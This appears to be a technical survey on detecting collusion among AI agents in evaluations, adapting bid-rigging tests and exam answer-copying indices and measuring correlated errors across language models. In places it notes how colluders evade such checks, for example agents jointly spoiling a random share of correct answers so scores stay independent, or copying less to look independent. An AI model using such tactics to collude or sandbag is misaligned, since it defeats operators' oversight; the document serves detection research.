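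The model assumes that once the public factors are fixed, one firm's cost gives no information about another's. A competitive firm bases its bid on its own cost, so the bids must be conditionally independent too. Cartels often break this condition by submitting phantom bids, deliberately set too high to win, to give the appearance of competition.

The second testable condition is exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid should depend on its own costs and its rivals' costs, but not on who the rivals are. If firm 1 bids lower when firm 3 is near the site, it should also bid lower when firm 2 is equally near and otherwise similar. If firm 1 is colluding with firm 2, it has less reason to do so. Exchangeability here concerns cost factors, whereas in de Finetti's theorem it concerns the order of the agents.

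Bajari and Ye's data cover 495 contracts for seal coating, a road treatment of oil and crushed rock, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. The market had a history of bid rigging. The owner of firm 2, the largest, had been sentenced to one year in prison for it in the 1980s, and the owners of firms 1 and 5 had paid fines.

The tests use only 138 auctions and 450 bids, because many contracts lacked an engineer's estimate of the cost. Bajari and Ye divided each bid by this estimate and fitted a regression with a fixed effect for each auction. The regression included the firm's distance from the site, how much of its capacity was in use, its experience in the state, and the distance and free capacity of its rivals. They then calculated the correlation between the two firms' residuals for each of the 23 pairs of large firms that had bid together at least four times. They tested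 exchangeability by checking whether two firms' bids responded in the same way to distance and capacity.

Five pairs failed one of the two tests at the 5 percent level:

| Firms | Auctions together | Residual correlation | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −0.74 | Conditional independence |
| 2 and 4 | 67 | −0.52 | Conditional independence |
| 5 and 14 | 10 | −0.70 | Conditional independence |
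| 6 and 7 | 7 | −0.79 | Conditional independence |
| 2 and 5 | 76 | −0.15 | Exchangeability |

Bajari and Ye set aside the three pairs of firms that rarely bid against each other and, according to people in the industry, worked in different submarkets. That left two pairs: firms 2 and 4, and firms 2 and 5.

All four failures of independence are negative correlations. Bajari and Ye note that phantom bidding could produce this pattern, since one firm bids high when the other bids low. The auction fixed effects could also produce it. These auctions had about 3.3 bidders on average, and by the formula above, independent bids leave residuals that correlate at −0.5 with three bidders and −0.33 with four. Bajari and Ye tested against zero, which gave firms 2 and 4 a test statistic of −4.7. Against −0.33, the statistic would be about −1.9, just short of significance. This calculation is rough because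 the right baseline depends on the other variables and on the size of the auctions where the two firms met. It doesn't rule out collusion, but it considerably weakens the evidence for it.

An omitted cost factor can also cause failures. In Bajari and Ye's first estimates, which left out experience in the state, many pairs of firms failed both tests. Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, who immediately pointed to the importance of knowing each state's regulations. The contractors had no similar explanation for firm 2's bidding with firms 4 and 5.

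Bajari and Ye therefore compared models of no collusion, collusion between firms 2 and 4, and collusion between firms 2 and 5. Each model implies different costs for the same bids, and so different markups. Two experienced bidders in the industry estimated that half of all markups were below 5 percent and 99 percent were below 15 percent. A tenth of the implied markups exceeded 24 percent under competition, 34 percent if firms 2 and 4 colluded, and 58 percent if firms 2 and 5 colluded.

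The competitive model fitted the experts' beliefs best and had a posterior probability of almost 1, but Bajari and Ye say that none of their tests is "definitive proof of competition or collusion". The comparison covers only three models, and even the competitive one implies more high markups than the experts thought plausible. Both experts ran firms among the eleven largest in the market, so they may have had an interest in the answer.

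### When competition and collusion fit equally well

Under Bajari and Ye's Theorem 6, bids cannot distinguish competition from a cartel that does not include every firm. The theorem applies when the observed cost factors do not vary and the bids meet every condition of the competitive model except exchangeability. The remaining conditions are that bids are independent, every firm's bids cover the same range, a higher bid always implies a higher cost, and the lowest and highest bids imply the same extreme costs for every firm.

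Nobody outside the firms sees their costs. If two firms compete, an observer can infer the cost that would make a given bid the best choice. If they collude, they face less competition and add a larger markup, so the same bid implies a lower cost. Both accounts fit the bids, and without variation in the cost factors, the observer can't rule out either one.

Schurter (2023), in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion*, describes an auction with three bidders in which the highest bid wins. A bid of 0.3 from bidder 1 implies that the object is worth 0.5 to it if everyone competes, or 0.6 if it colludes with bidder 2. Now a fourth bidder enters for unrelated reasons. An observer who wrongly assumes competition will find that the most the object could be worth to bidder 1 has risen from 0.83 to 0.93, although the newcomer cannot have changed the object's value to bidder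 1. If the observer correctly assumes collusion, the maximum stays at 1. Schurter's test checks for such shifts. Tests of independence and exchangeability flag colluders no more often than honest bidders if the colluders always bid as if they were seriously competing with the outsiders.

Variation in costs does not expose every cartel either. Bajari and Ye describe a cartel of all the firms, where each calculates its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount. These bids meet all the conditions of competition. In 2003 they knew of no documented cartel that had deliberately passed both tests, though the Ticino road-building cartel in Switzerland may be a later example.

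### From bids to scores

The parts of the auction analysis correspond to parts of an evaluation as follows.

| Auction | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Firm | Agent |
| Contract | Task |
| Bid | Score |
| Engineer's estimate | A difficulty rating that does not depend on the agents' scores |
| Distance, capacity, local experience | How well a task suits an agent, such as its strength in the subject |
| Private cost | Luck on the task |
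| Conditional independence of bids | No residual correlation beyond the honest baseline |
| Exchangeability | An agent's scores do not depend on which other agents take part |

The engineer's estimate is worth imitating because colluding agents cannot distort a difficulty rating that someone else made before the evaluation. The exchangeability test requires the line-up of agents to vary between evaluations. If the same agents take every task together, the operator cannot see whether agent A does better when agent B is present.

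The analogy is weakest where it relies on competition. Bidders want the same contract, and economic theory predicts how an honest firm responds to its rivals. Agents that receive separate scores may have no reason to respond to one another and may not know the others exist. This makes an honest agent simpler to describe, since its scores should not depend on the other agents. But it also means no theory of profit links a score to a hidden cost, so the proof of Theorem 6 does not apply.

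Part of the theorem's lesson applies to agents. The theorem concerns colluders whose bids are already independent, and agents can collude in a similar way. If two agents agree that each will spoil a random tenth of its correct answers, their scores remain independent given the task and resemble those of slightly weaker honest agents.

Independent private costs are also an assumption, and honest firms might share information about what a job will cost. *Missing Bids* drops this assumption and calculates bounds on how much of the observed bidding is non-competitive, under very general assumptions about what the firms know. This works because competitive firms still have to maximise their profits. An operator who drops the assumption that honest agents' luck is unrelated has no similar condition to rely on, unless the agents also compete for a reward.

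## What identical wrong answers add to scores

A pass/fail score records whether an agent succeeded but not what it answered. When two agents fail the same task, the task's difficulty may explain both failures, but it less easily explains why both gave the same unusual wrong answer. An operator who keeps the answers as well as the scores can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the scores equally well.

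### What one match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose agents A and B give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. If B copies every answer from A, a match is certain. If B works alone, the probability of a match is p, the share of honest agents that choose A's answer. The likelihood ratio for copying over working alone is therefore 1/p.

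Suppose 80 percent of honest agents answer a question correctly and 5 percent choose each of the four wrong options. A shared correct answer yields a likelihood ratio of 1/0.80, or 1.25, which is very weak evidence of collusion. A shared wrong answer yields 1/0.05, or 20. But if 40 percent of agents choose a particular wrong option on another question, a match on it yields only 2.5. The ratio depends on how rare the answer is, so a shared correct answer that only 5 percent of agents found would also yield 20.

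If the operator keeps only pass/fail marks, the shared wrong option on the first question is recorded as a shared failure. Honest agents fail that question 20 percent of the time, so the ratio drops from 20 to 5. Ratios from separate questions multiply if an honest agent's errors on them are unrelated. Five shared wrong options of this kind give a ratio of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, while five shared failures give 5⁵, or 3,125, about a thousandth as much.

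Scoring can also make evidence against copying look like evidence for it. If A and B give different wrong answers to a question, B did not copy A's answer to that question, but the score table still records a shared failure.

If B copies only a random share c of A's answers and works alone on the rest, the likelihood ratio for copying over independent work is 1 − c + c/p for a match and 1 − c for a mismatch, where p is the probability that B would match A without copying.

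| Result | Honest share (p) | Ratio if B copies everything | Ratio if B copies 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 80% | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Same rare wrong option | 5% | 20 | 6.7 |
| Same popular wrong option | 40% | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Both fail, answers not kept | 20% | 5 | 2.2 |
| Different answers | – | 0 | 0.7 |

Over 100 questions of the first kind, two honest agents share about four failures and choose the same wrong option about once. If B copies 30 percent of A's answers, they share about nine failures and choose the same wrong option almost seven times. The operator would notice the increase from one identical wrong answer to seven much more easily than the increase from four shared failures to nine.

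### Indices from educational testing

Examiners have long used similar reasoning to find students who copied. *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters* (Sunbul and Yormaz, 2018) cites detection methods from as early as 1927. An answer-copying index measures how unusual the agreement between two people's answers would be if they had worked separately. The main indices differ in which matches they count and in how they predict the matches between people who worked honestly.

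| Index | What it counts | How it predicts honest matches |
|---|---|---|
| Error similarity analysis | Identical wrong answers, among questions both people got wrong | One probability of agreement for all these questions |
| K-index | Identical wrong answers, among questions the suspected source got wrong | From people with as many wrong answers as the suspected copier |
| ω (omega) | All identical answers | From a model of how people of a given ability choose each option |
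| Generalized binomial test | All identical answers | From a similar model, with an exact distribution |
| M4 | Identical correct and identical wrong answers, separately | From a similar model, with an exact joint distribution |

Error similarity analysis has the simplest arithmetic. The online guide *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)* repeats the inventors' example of two people who got the same 20 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 18 of them. If each person chooses at random among four wrong options, the probability that they agree is 1/4 on any one question and about one in 620 million on 18 or more of the 20.

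Some indices don't model chance agreement. The index described in *Harpp and Hogan (1993) Response Similarity Index* is the share of two people's common errors that are identical, so a pair who agree on four of their five common errors get 0.80. A pair who agree on forty of fifty also get 0.80, although chance would produce that result far less often.

The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, used the K-index on part of the SAT, a university admissions test. The index compares how many wrong answers a suspected copier shares with the suspected source to how many other test takers share with that source. Suppose the suspected source gave 20 wrong answers, and people with as many wrong answers as the suspected copier gave five of the same ones on average. The probability of each match is then 5/20, or 0.25. If the suspected copier gave 12 of the same wrong answers,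 the K-index is the binomial probability of 12 or more matches out of 20, about 0.0009.

Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, found that the K-index should be conservative in typical use, tending to overstate the probability of a chance match. This protects honest people, but the index misses much of the copying. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, point out that the index has no power if the source made no errors, and they found its power quite low even when the source made many. Likewise, copying from an agent that makes no errors leaves no identical wrong answers to count.

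Wollack's ω counts matching correct answers as well:

ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation of matches

Suppose a test has 40 questions, and an honest person of the suspected copier's ability would give the source's answer with probability 0.7 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half. The expected number of matches is 20 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4 = 22. Each question adds p(1 − p) to the variance, so the variance is 20 × 0.21 + 20 × 0.24 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3. If the examiner observes 31 matches, ω = (31 − 22)/3 = 3. On a long test, an honest pair's ω approximately follows the standard normal curve, so the probability that it is 3 or more is about 0.0013.

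In simulations with 100 and 500 test takers, Sotaridona and Meijer (*Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, 2002) found that ω detected more copying than several versions of the K-index. The generalized binomial test replaces the normal curve with the exact distribution of the number of matches. With the probabilities in the example above, it gives about 0.0018.

A count of all matches gives a shared correct answer the same weight as a shared rare error. ω partly corrects for this, because the source's rare answers lower the expected number of matches. M4, which Maynes proposed in 2014, goes further by counting matching correct answers and matching wrong answers separately. *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R* (Zopluoglu, 2019) works through an eight-question example. When two people have five matching answers, the probability of a result at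 least that extreme is 0.53 if all five are correct, 0.45 if three are correct and two are wrong, and 0.004 if all five are wrong. The generalized binomial test would treat all three results alike.

Zopluoglu also shows how to compute M4 from pass/fail data, where a matching wrong answer means only that both people failed the question. On the question that 80 percent answer correctly, two honest people both fail 4 percent of the time but choose the same wrong option only 1 percent of the time. In one pass/fail data set, two strong test takers passed the same 40 of 56 questions and failed the same three. Under M4, the probability of similarity at least this extreme was 0.56.

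### When the model of honest answering is wrong

Each index relies on an estimate of how often honest people would match, and small errors in that estimate can produce many false accusations. Suppose the examiner in the ω example assumes match probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, but the true values are 0.8 and 0.5. If the examiner flags pairs with 32 or more matches, the false positive rate will be about one in 41 rather than the expected one in 1,900 or so.

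Error similarity analysis is just as sensitive to how often honest people choose the same wrong answer. Suppose 70 percent of the people who get each question wrong choose the same wrong option, and 10 percent choose each of the other three. Two people who both get a question wrong independently then agree with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, compared with 0.25 if all four wrong options were equally popular. The probability of at least 18 agreements in 20 rises from one in 620 million to about one in 2,600.

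ω estimates these probabilities with the nominal response model, which extends item response models from pass/fail results to individual options. Each option has an intercept ξ for its general appeal and a slope λ for how its appeal changes with ability θ. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(ξ + λθ), so the model can represent a wrong option that mainly attracts weaker test takers.

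Sunbul and Yormaz tested ω on simulated answers to an 80-question test. Its false positive rate was mostly close to or below the intended rate, which was at most 5 percent. But for some combinations of below-average abilities, 11 percent of honest pairs were flagged. That figure is imprecise because each combination had only 100 honest pairs.

They then had one person copy 20 answers from another. ω usually detected the copying when the copied questions were hard, but when they were easy, its power ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the two people's abilities, and was especially low when both were strong. This fits the likelihood ratios, because a strong source usually answers an easy question correctly, as does nearly every other strong person. Sunbul and Yormaz also report a 2012 study by Zopluoglu and Davenport in which ω and the generalized binomial test rarely detected small amounts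 of copying. When the source's ability was well above average, power stayed below 50 percent unless the copier took at least half of the source's answers.

### Twelve Colombian examinations

If an examiner knows the true match probabilities, the most powerful test based on the number of matches, at any false positive rate, is to flag pairs whose count exceeds a cut-off. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014) prove this in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*. Copying raises the probability of a match to 1 on the copied questions, so a higher count is stronger evidence of copying whichever questions were copied, and the examiner doesn't need to guess which ones they were.

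The proof covers only the number of matches. An examiner who also looks at which answers match can do better by giving more weight to matches on rare answers, as the likelihood ratio does.

Real examiners have to estimate the probabilities. Romero and colleagues compared eight versions of ω and Wesolowsky's γ on twelve Colombian school exams from 2009. The exams tested fifth- and ninth-graders in mathematics, language and science, and each had 36 to 54 questions. γ uses a simpler model than ω. It estimates a student's probability of answering a question correctly from the student's total score and the share of students who got the question right. It estimates the appeal of each wrong option from the choices of students who answered wrongly.

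For each examination, Romero and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of students who had sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. They set each index to flag one honest pair in 1,000. The most reliable versions flagged about that many or fewer, but the worst flagged 1.7 to 2.6 per 1,000. They then simulated copying by replacing some of one student's answers with those of another student, the source. Among the versions that stayed near or below the intended rate, a version of ω that took the source's answers as given and used the normal curve detected the simulated copying most often. It flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 honest pairs per 1,000, depending on the examination.

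These rates apply to honest students from different rooms. Students in the same room also attended the same school, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that people with similar educational backgrounds are likely to give similar answers. Honest classmates could therefore produce more false positives than the study measured. An operator who calibrates a test on unrelated agents and applies it to closely related ones would have the same problem.

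Romero and colleagues next applied ω to students in the same rooms. Most schools supervised their own students, while government officials supervised two smaller samples. In most of the examinations, ω flagged a smaller share of pairs where officials supervised. This could show that ω detects copying or that officials deter it, but each conclusion assumes the other. The three samples also differed in school size, which suggests that schools were not assigned entirely at random, and students under official supervision received different versions of the test, which could itself have reduced copying.

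The timetable is better evidence that shared schooling did not cause all the similarity between classmates' answers. In May every student took the same subject at the same time, while in October only a third of students took a given subject in each session. Classmates shared a school in both months but had fewer people to copy from in October, and ω flagged far fewer pairs that month, except in ninth-grade language. Students in the two months may still have differed in other ways, since schools with different academic calendars sat the examinations at different times.

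When such an index flags more than 60 percent of the students in a room, the Colombian examination authority makes everyone there resit the examination under stricter supervision. It does not use the index to accuse individual students. Romero and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of pairs tested before counting the flags.

### Copying between data sources

Database researchers independently developed a similar test for websites that copy facts from one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the observation that a fact usually has one true value and many false ones, so two independent websites will often agree on the true value but rarely give the same false one.

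In their basic model, each source makes errors at rate ε, the n possible false values are equally likely, and a copier copies a share c of its values. The likelihood ratios for one fact are:

- shared false value: 1 − c + cn/ε
- shared true value: 1 − c + c/(1 − ε)
- different values: 1 − c

With perfect copying, four possible false values and an error rate of 0.2, a shared false value is 20 times as likely if one source copied the other as if they worked independently, and a shared true value is 1.25 times as likely, as in the multiple-choice example. For a set of book listings, Dong and colleagues assumed 100 false values, an error rate of 0.2 and a copier that copies 80% of its values. Under those assumptions, a shared false value is about 400 times as likely with copying as without it, a shared true value is 1.2 times as likely, and a disagreement is 0.2 times as likely.

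Unlike an examiner, someone comparing websites may have no answer key. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which values are true and estimating which sources copy. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three employers, all correctly, and the method initially estimates a probability of 0.87 that one copied from the other. That probability falls to 0.18 once the method has estimated which employers are correct. The probability of copying stays high for the three sources that share false values.

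Dong and colleagues also applied the method to 877 online bookstores. Of the 2,916 pairs of stores that listed at least ten of the same books, a version that also allows for differences in accuracy and for similar author lists identified 508 as likely to be dependent. They had no independent record of which stores had copied, so they checked the authors the method chose for 100 books against the names on the covers. It was right for 83 books, compared with 71 for a simple majority vote. The improvement suggests that the method discounted some copied errors, but the test didn't measure the false positive rate for pairs of stores.

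Their definition counts two sources as dependent if both copied from a third, so it does not distinguish coordination from separate use of the same leaked answer key. Copiers can also escape detection by copying less. In simulations, it took about 500 sources that copied 80 percent of their values from one dishonest source to make the method accept a single false value. When they copied only 50 percent and chose the rest at random, six were enough, because they looked independent.

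### Popular misconceptions

Honest agents may give the same wrong answer because they share a misconception. If a wrong answer is popular everywhere, an operator can account for this by estimating its popularity, which is why the option chosen by 40 percent of agents yields 2.5 instead of 20. Dong and colleagues similarly extend their model by replacing 1/n with the probability that two sources in error agree. If that probability is one half, a shared false value in the bookstore setting yields about 8 instead of 400. A further extension allows for the chance that a widespread "false" value is true, which also weakens the evidence for copying.

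The popularity of rare answers is harder to estimate. Suppose that among 20 agents, only A and B choose a particular wrong option. If the operator counts A and B, the option's estimated popularity is 10 percent and the likelihood ratio is 10, but if the operator leaves them out, the estimate is zero and the ratio is infinite. Even if each honest agent had a 10 percent chance of choosing the option, there would be a 15 percent chance that none of the other 18 chose it. The operator needs results from many more honest agents to know whether a ratio of 20 or 100 is justified.

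A single misconception may also cause several errors. Suppose 5 percent of honest agents hold a false belief that leads to the same wrong answers on five questions. An operator who treats the five matches as separate evidence will calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.2 million. The correct ratio is 20, because an honest agent that makes one of these errors makes all five. The indices above assume that honest answers to different questions are unrelated once ability is fixed, so they can give misleading results when agents share a misconception, even if the popularity used for each option is correct.

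An answer can also be rare overall but common within a small group. Suppose a tenth of all agents learned from a source that contains a mistake, and 41 percent of them choose a particular wrong option. Only 1 percent of the other agents choose it, so 5 percent of all agents do. When two members of the group choose it, the operator calculates a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, but the correct ratio is 1/0.41, or about 2.4. Over five unrelated questions like this, the operator calculates 3.2 million instead of about 86. The nominal response model doesn't solve this, because it lets an option's popularity vary with ability but not with background. The operator would need to know how often honest agents with the same background choose the option. For language models, background can include training data or the base model.

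## Agents built alike: shared models, data and sources

Two honest language models can make the same unusual mistakes even after an operator has allowed for each question's difficulty and each wrong option's popularity. The answer-copying indices assume that honest agents' errors are independent once those two factors are fixed. This assumption often fails for language models because many have a shared lineage. Agents have a shared lineage if they have a common base model, training data, developer or prompt, any of which can make them alike without communication.

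### How honest models come to share errors

A base model is a general model that its developer or others then adapt. Two models adapted from the same base can inherit the same gaps in knowledge. Models with different bases may still have learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can carry errors from one company's models to another's. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on text from its own R1 model, so the resulting model may share errors with both Llama and R1.

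Agents may also share parts of their setup other than the model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that agents should be compared by their complete configuration, including the model, instructions, memory, tools and past interactions. Two agents with unrelated models but the same search tool might read the same outdated page and fail the same task.

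Some shared errors come from the format of the test. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15 and 16 percent of the time, whichever answer was listed there. Two agents that guess only among A, B and C will match a third of the time, rather than the quarter expected if they guess among all four.

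Flawed questions have a similar effect. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that some of their hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another offered the contradictory answer "thirty percent (10%)". A wrong answer key is worse, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Ding suspects that a minority of GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

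### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
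| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. A plausible wrong option could raise agreement among related and unrelated models alike, so the difference between the two groups is better evidence of an effect of lineage. On HuggingFace, a common developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a common base architecture added 7.6, after allowing for accuracy, size and other features. Two otherwise average models would agree on about 40 percent of their shared errors if unrelated and 54 percent if they shared both a developer and an architecture. On Helm, where many developers do not disclose the architecture, a common developer added 2.2 points.

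Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and on 52 percent if both are one standard deviation below. They conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve.

Wrong answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. Two honest models each give the true answer 95 percent of the time and otherwise pick a false one at random, independently of each other. Both are marked wrong on about 22 questions, and on 87 percent of those they give the same answer, usually the true one. If the models give the true answer only 60 percent of the time, they agree on just 35 percent of their shared errors,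 because most of those errors are real mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and compared the ratings with human ratings of 450 of those pairings. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every model appears to rate it too high.

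The features that Kim and colleagues recorded, such as developer and accuracy, explain 34 percent of the variation in similarity across pairs on HuggingFace, 61 percent on Helm and 42 percent for the résumés. An operator who knows these features can therefore only roughly predict how similar a pair will be.

Predictions can be far off, as with one pair of models on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both failed about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, or all but roughly four of about 3,100. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to be an extension of the other's language model, agreed on 97 percent of the questions they both failed. Communication is unlikely to explain matching answers to a fixed list of leaderboard questions. A common origin is a more natural explanation, but Kim and colleagues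 know of no publicly stated link between text-unicorn and Palmyra.

A more recent figure looks equally striking but is harder to interpret. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models the same 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, with identical prompts and the sampling temperature at zero. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If this is the share of pairs of failing models that chose the same option, random choice among three wrong options would give 33 percent. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would give 67 percent when two models failed a question and 100 percent when only one did. Either way, the result covers one subject and 15 models, and it does not show whether the models agreed because of shared lineage or because some wrong options were tempting.

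### What to count as chance

Raw agreement can also fail to show lineage. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, which put Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that shared answers reflect competence more than training lineage. But Opus and Gemini were right on 87 and 91 percent of the questions, so both would be right on at least 78 percent even if they had nothing else in common. Sonnet was right on only 80 percent, so it could disagree with Opus more often.

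Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that adjusts for this, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models match if each draws its answer from its own probabilities for the options. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products; the measure then averages over questions. For questions with m options,

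chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option if they spread their errors evenly.

With five options and p₁ = p₂ = 0.8, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. If the models agree 72 percent of the time, CAPA is 0.07/0.35, or 0.2. Zero means they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 is the maximum.

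CAPA therefore doesn't rise merely because two models are accurate. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, unlike a correlation of pass/fail scores. It also uses the models' probabilities, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as similar even though their top answers differ.

But CAPA does not correct for task difficulty, because its chance baseline assumes that each model is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose two honest agents independently answer a test of five-option questions, half easy and half hard. Each is right with probability 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. They agree 51 percent of the time, while the formula gives a chance level of 31 percent, so CAPA is 0.29. An operator would be wrong to read that as evidence of shared lineage, let alone collusion.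 CAPA also rises when some wrong options are more popular than others.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models in five bands of accuracy and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers, to keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result. This removes relationships within a company but not between companies. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which they take as a sign that difficulty does not explain the rise. Difficulty may still explain part of the average level of similarity.

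They also found that nine language models, acting as judges without an answer key, gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Two honest agents related to the judge can both gain marks this way on the same questions, which makes their scores correlate.

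Other baselines account for different causes of agreement. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. For the questions that both models in a pair failed, he used a permutation test, which shuffles the wrong answers across questions while keeping how often each model chose each letter. The shuffled answers show how often the models would match from letter preferences alone.

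| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both failed | Same wrong option | Expected from letter preferences | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

Letter preferences probably don't explain the first two results, but a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key still could, because scrambling the answers breaks the link between a question and its most tempting wrong option. With 12 to 15 questions per pair, two or three different answers would change the result considerably, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

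Tieman and Markou address tempting options with a leave-the-pair-out baseline. They ran 38 models five times on ten groups of benchmark questions. For each of the 703 pairs, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They then multiplied the average by the probability that both models in the pair are wrong, given that at least one is:

p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

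Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' overall error rates. If each model is wrong 40 percent of the time, this probability is 0.25. If the other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected rate of identical errors is 0.125. If errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, the expected rate would be 0.083. An operator who ignored popular errors would therefore set the baseline a third too low.

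This baseline adjusts for which errors are popular but not fully for which questions are hard, because it uses one overall error rate per model. For the two honest agents with easy and hard questions, it predicts that both fail a third of the questions that at least one fails, but the true figure is 69 percent. If their wrong answers match half the time, their excess over the baseline is 0.22 out of a maximum of 1, although they share only the questions. The average excess in Tieman and Markou's data was about 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how alike the models' writing was, so difficulty could in principle account for all of it. The 703 pairs also amount to fewer than 703 independent observations, because each model appears in 37 of them.

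### Two copies of one model

Two copies of the same model are the extreme case of shared lineage. Suppose half of all agents pass each task, so every task looks equally hard, but one model passes half of the tasks with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05. The scores of two isolated copies of this model correlate at 0.81, and adjusting for task difficulty does not change this correlation.

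Ding's main data show how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Fifty-three people on a university course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89 percent of its answers to a question on average. Two runs with the same prompt would therefore match on at least 79 percent of questions (0.89²). In many of those matches both answers would be wrong, because the most common answer was correct only 48 percent of the time.

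Many of these errors also persisted across prompts. On 28 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question, meaning that at least 80 percent of its answers were the same and at most 30 percent were correct. On average, only two or three people tried each question under the same conditions, and the runs may not have been fully independent because members of the course may have shared code.

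An operator can compare two suspected copies with other copies known to have worked alone, but the correlation between copies is already so high that collusion can raise it only a little. If one copy in the example takes 30 percent of its results from the other, their correlation rises from 0.81 to 0.87, while the same copying between unrelated agents would raise it from 0 to 0.30. With 100 tasks, the increase is only about one standard error for the copies and about three for the unrelated agents.

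The full answers can help if the model's answers sometimes vary. An operator can run the model many times to learn how often it gives each answer. A match on an answer that it gives once in 50 runs has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of copying, while a match on its usual answer, which it gives 89 percent of the time, is almost no evidence. At a temperature of zero, the copies rarely vary, so this evidence largely disappears.

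### Two workers and one chatbot

Two people who each consult the same chatbot may agree almost as closely as two copies of a model, though the people may add knowledge of their own. They are not colluding, even if the rules forbid chatbots, and neither are agents that copy from the same leaked answer key.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to measure what such workers add when nobody has an answer key. Their method extends peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's answers to the same questions. Ordinary peer prediction can reward chatbot users because they agree so well. Zhang and colleagues instead measure agreement conditional on the chatbot's answers. For yes/no questions, the method works as follows:

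1. Put the questions to the chatbot and group them by its answer.
2. Within each group, find how often two workers agree on the same question.
3. Subtract how often one worker's answer to a question agrees with the other's answer to a different question in the same group.

Suppose yes and no are equally common and the chatbot is right 70 percent of the time. Two honest workers are each right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the chatbot's. They agree on 68 percent of questions, while two workers who always copy the chatbot agree on all of them. But among the questions where the chatbot says yes, the copiers' answers also always match across different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. The honest workers' answers to different questions in this group match 53 percent of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15.

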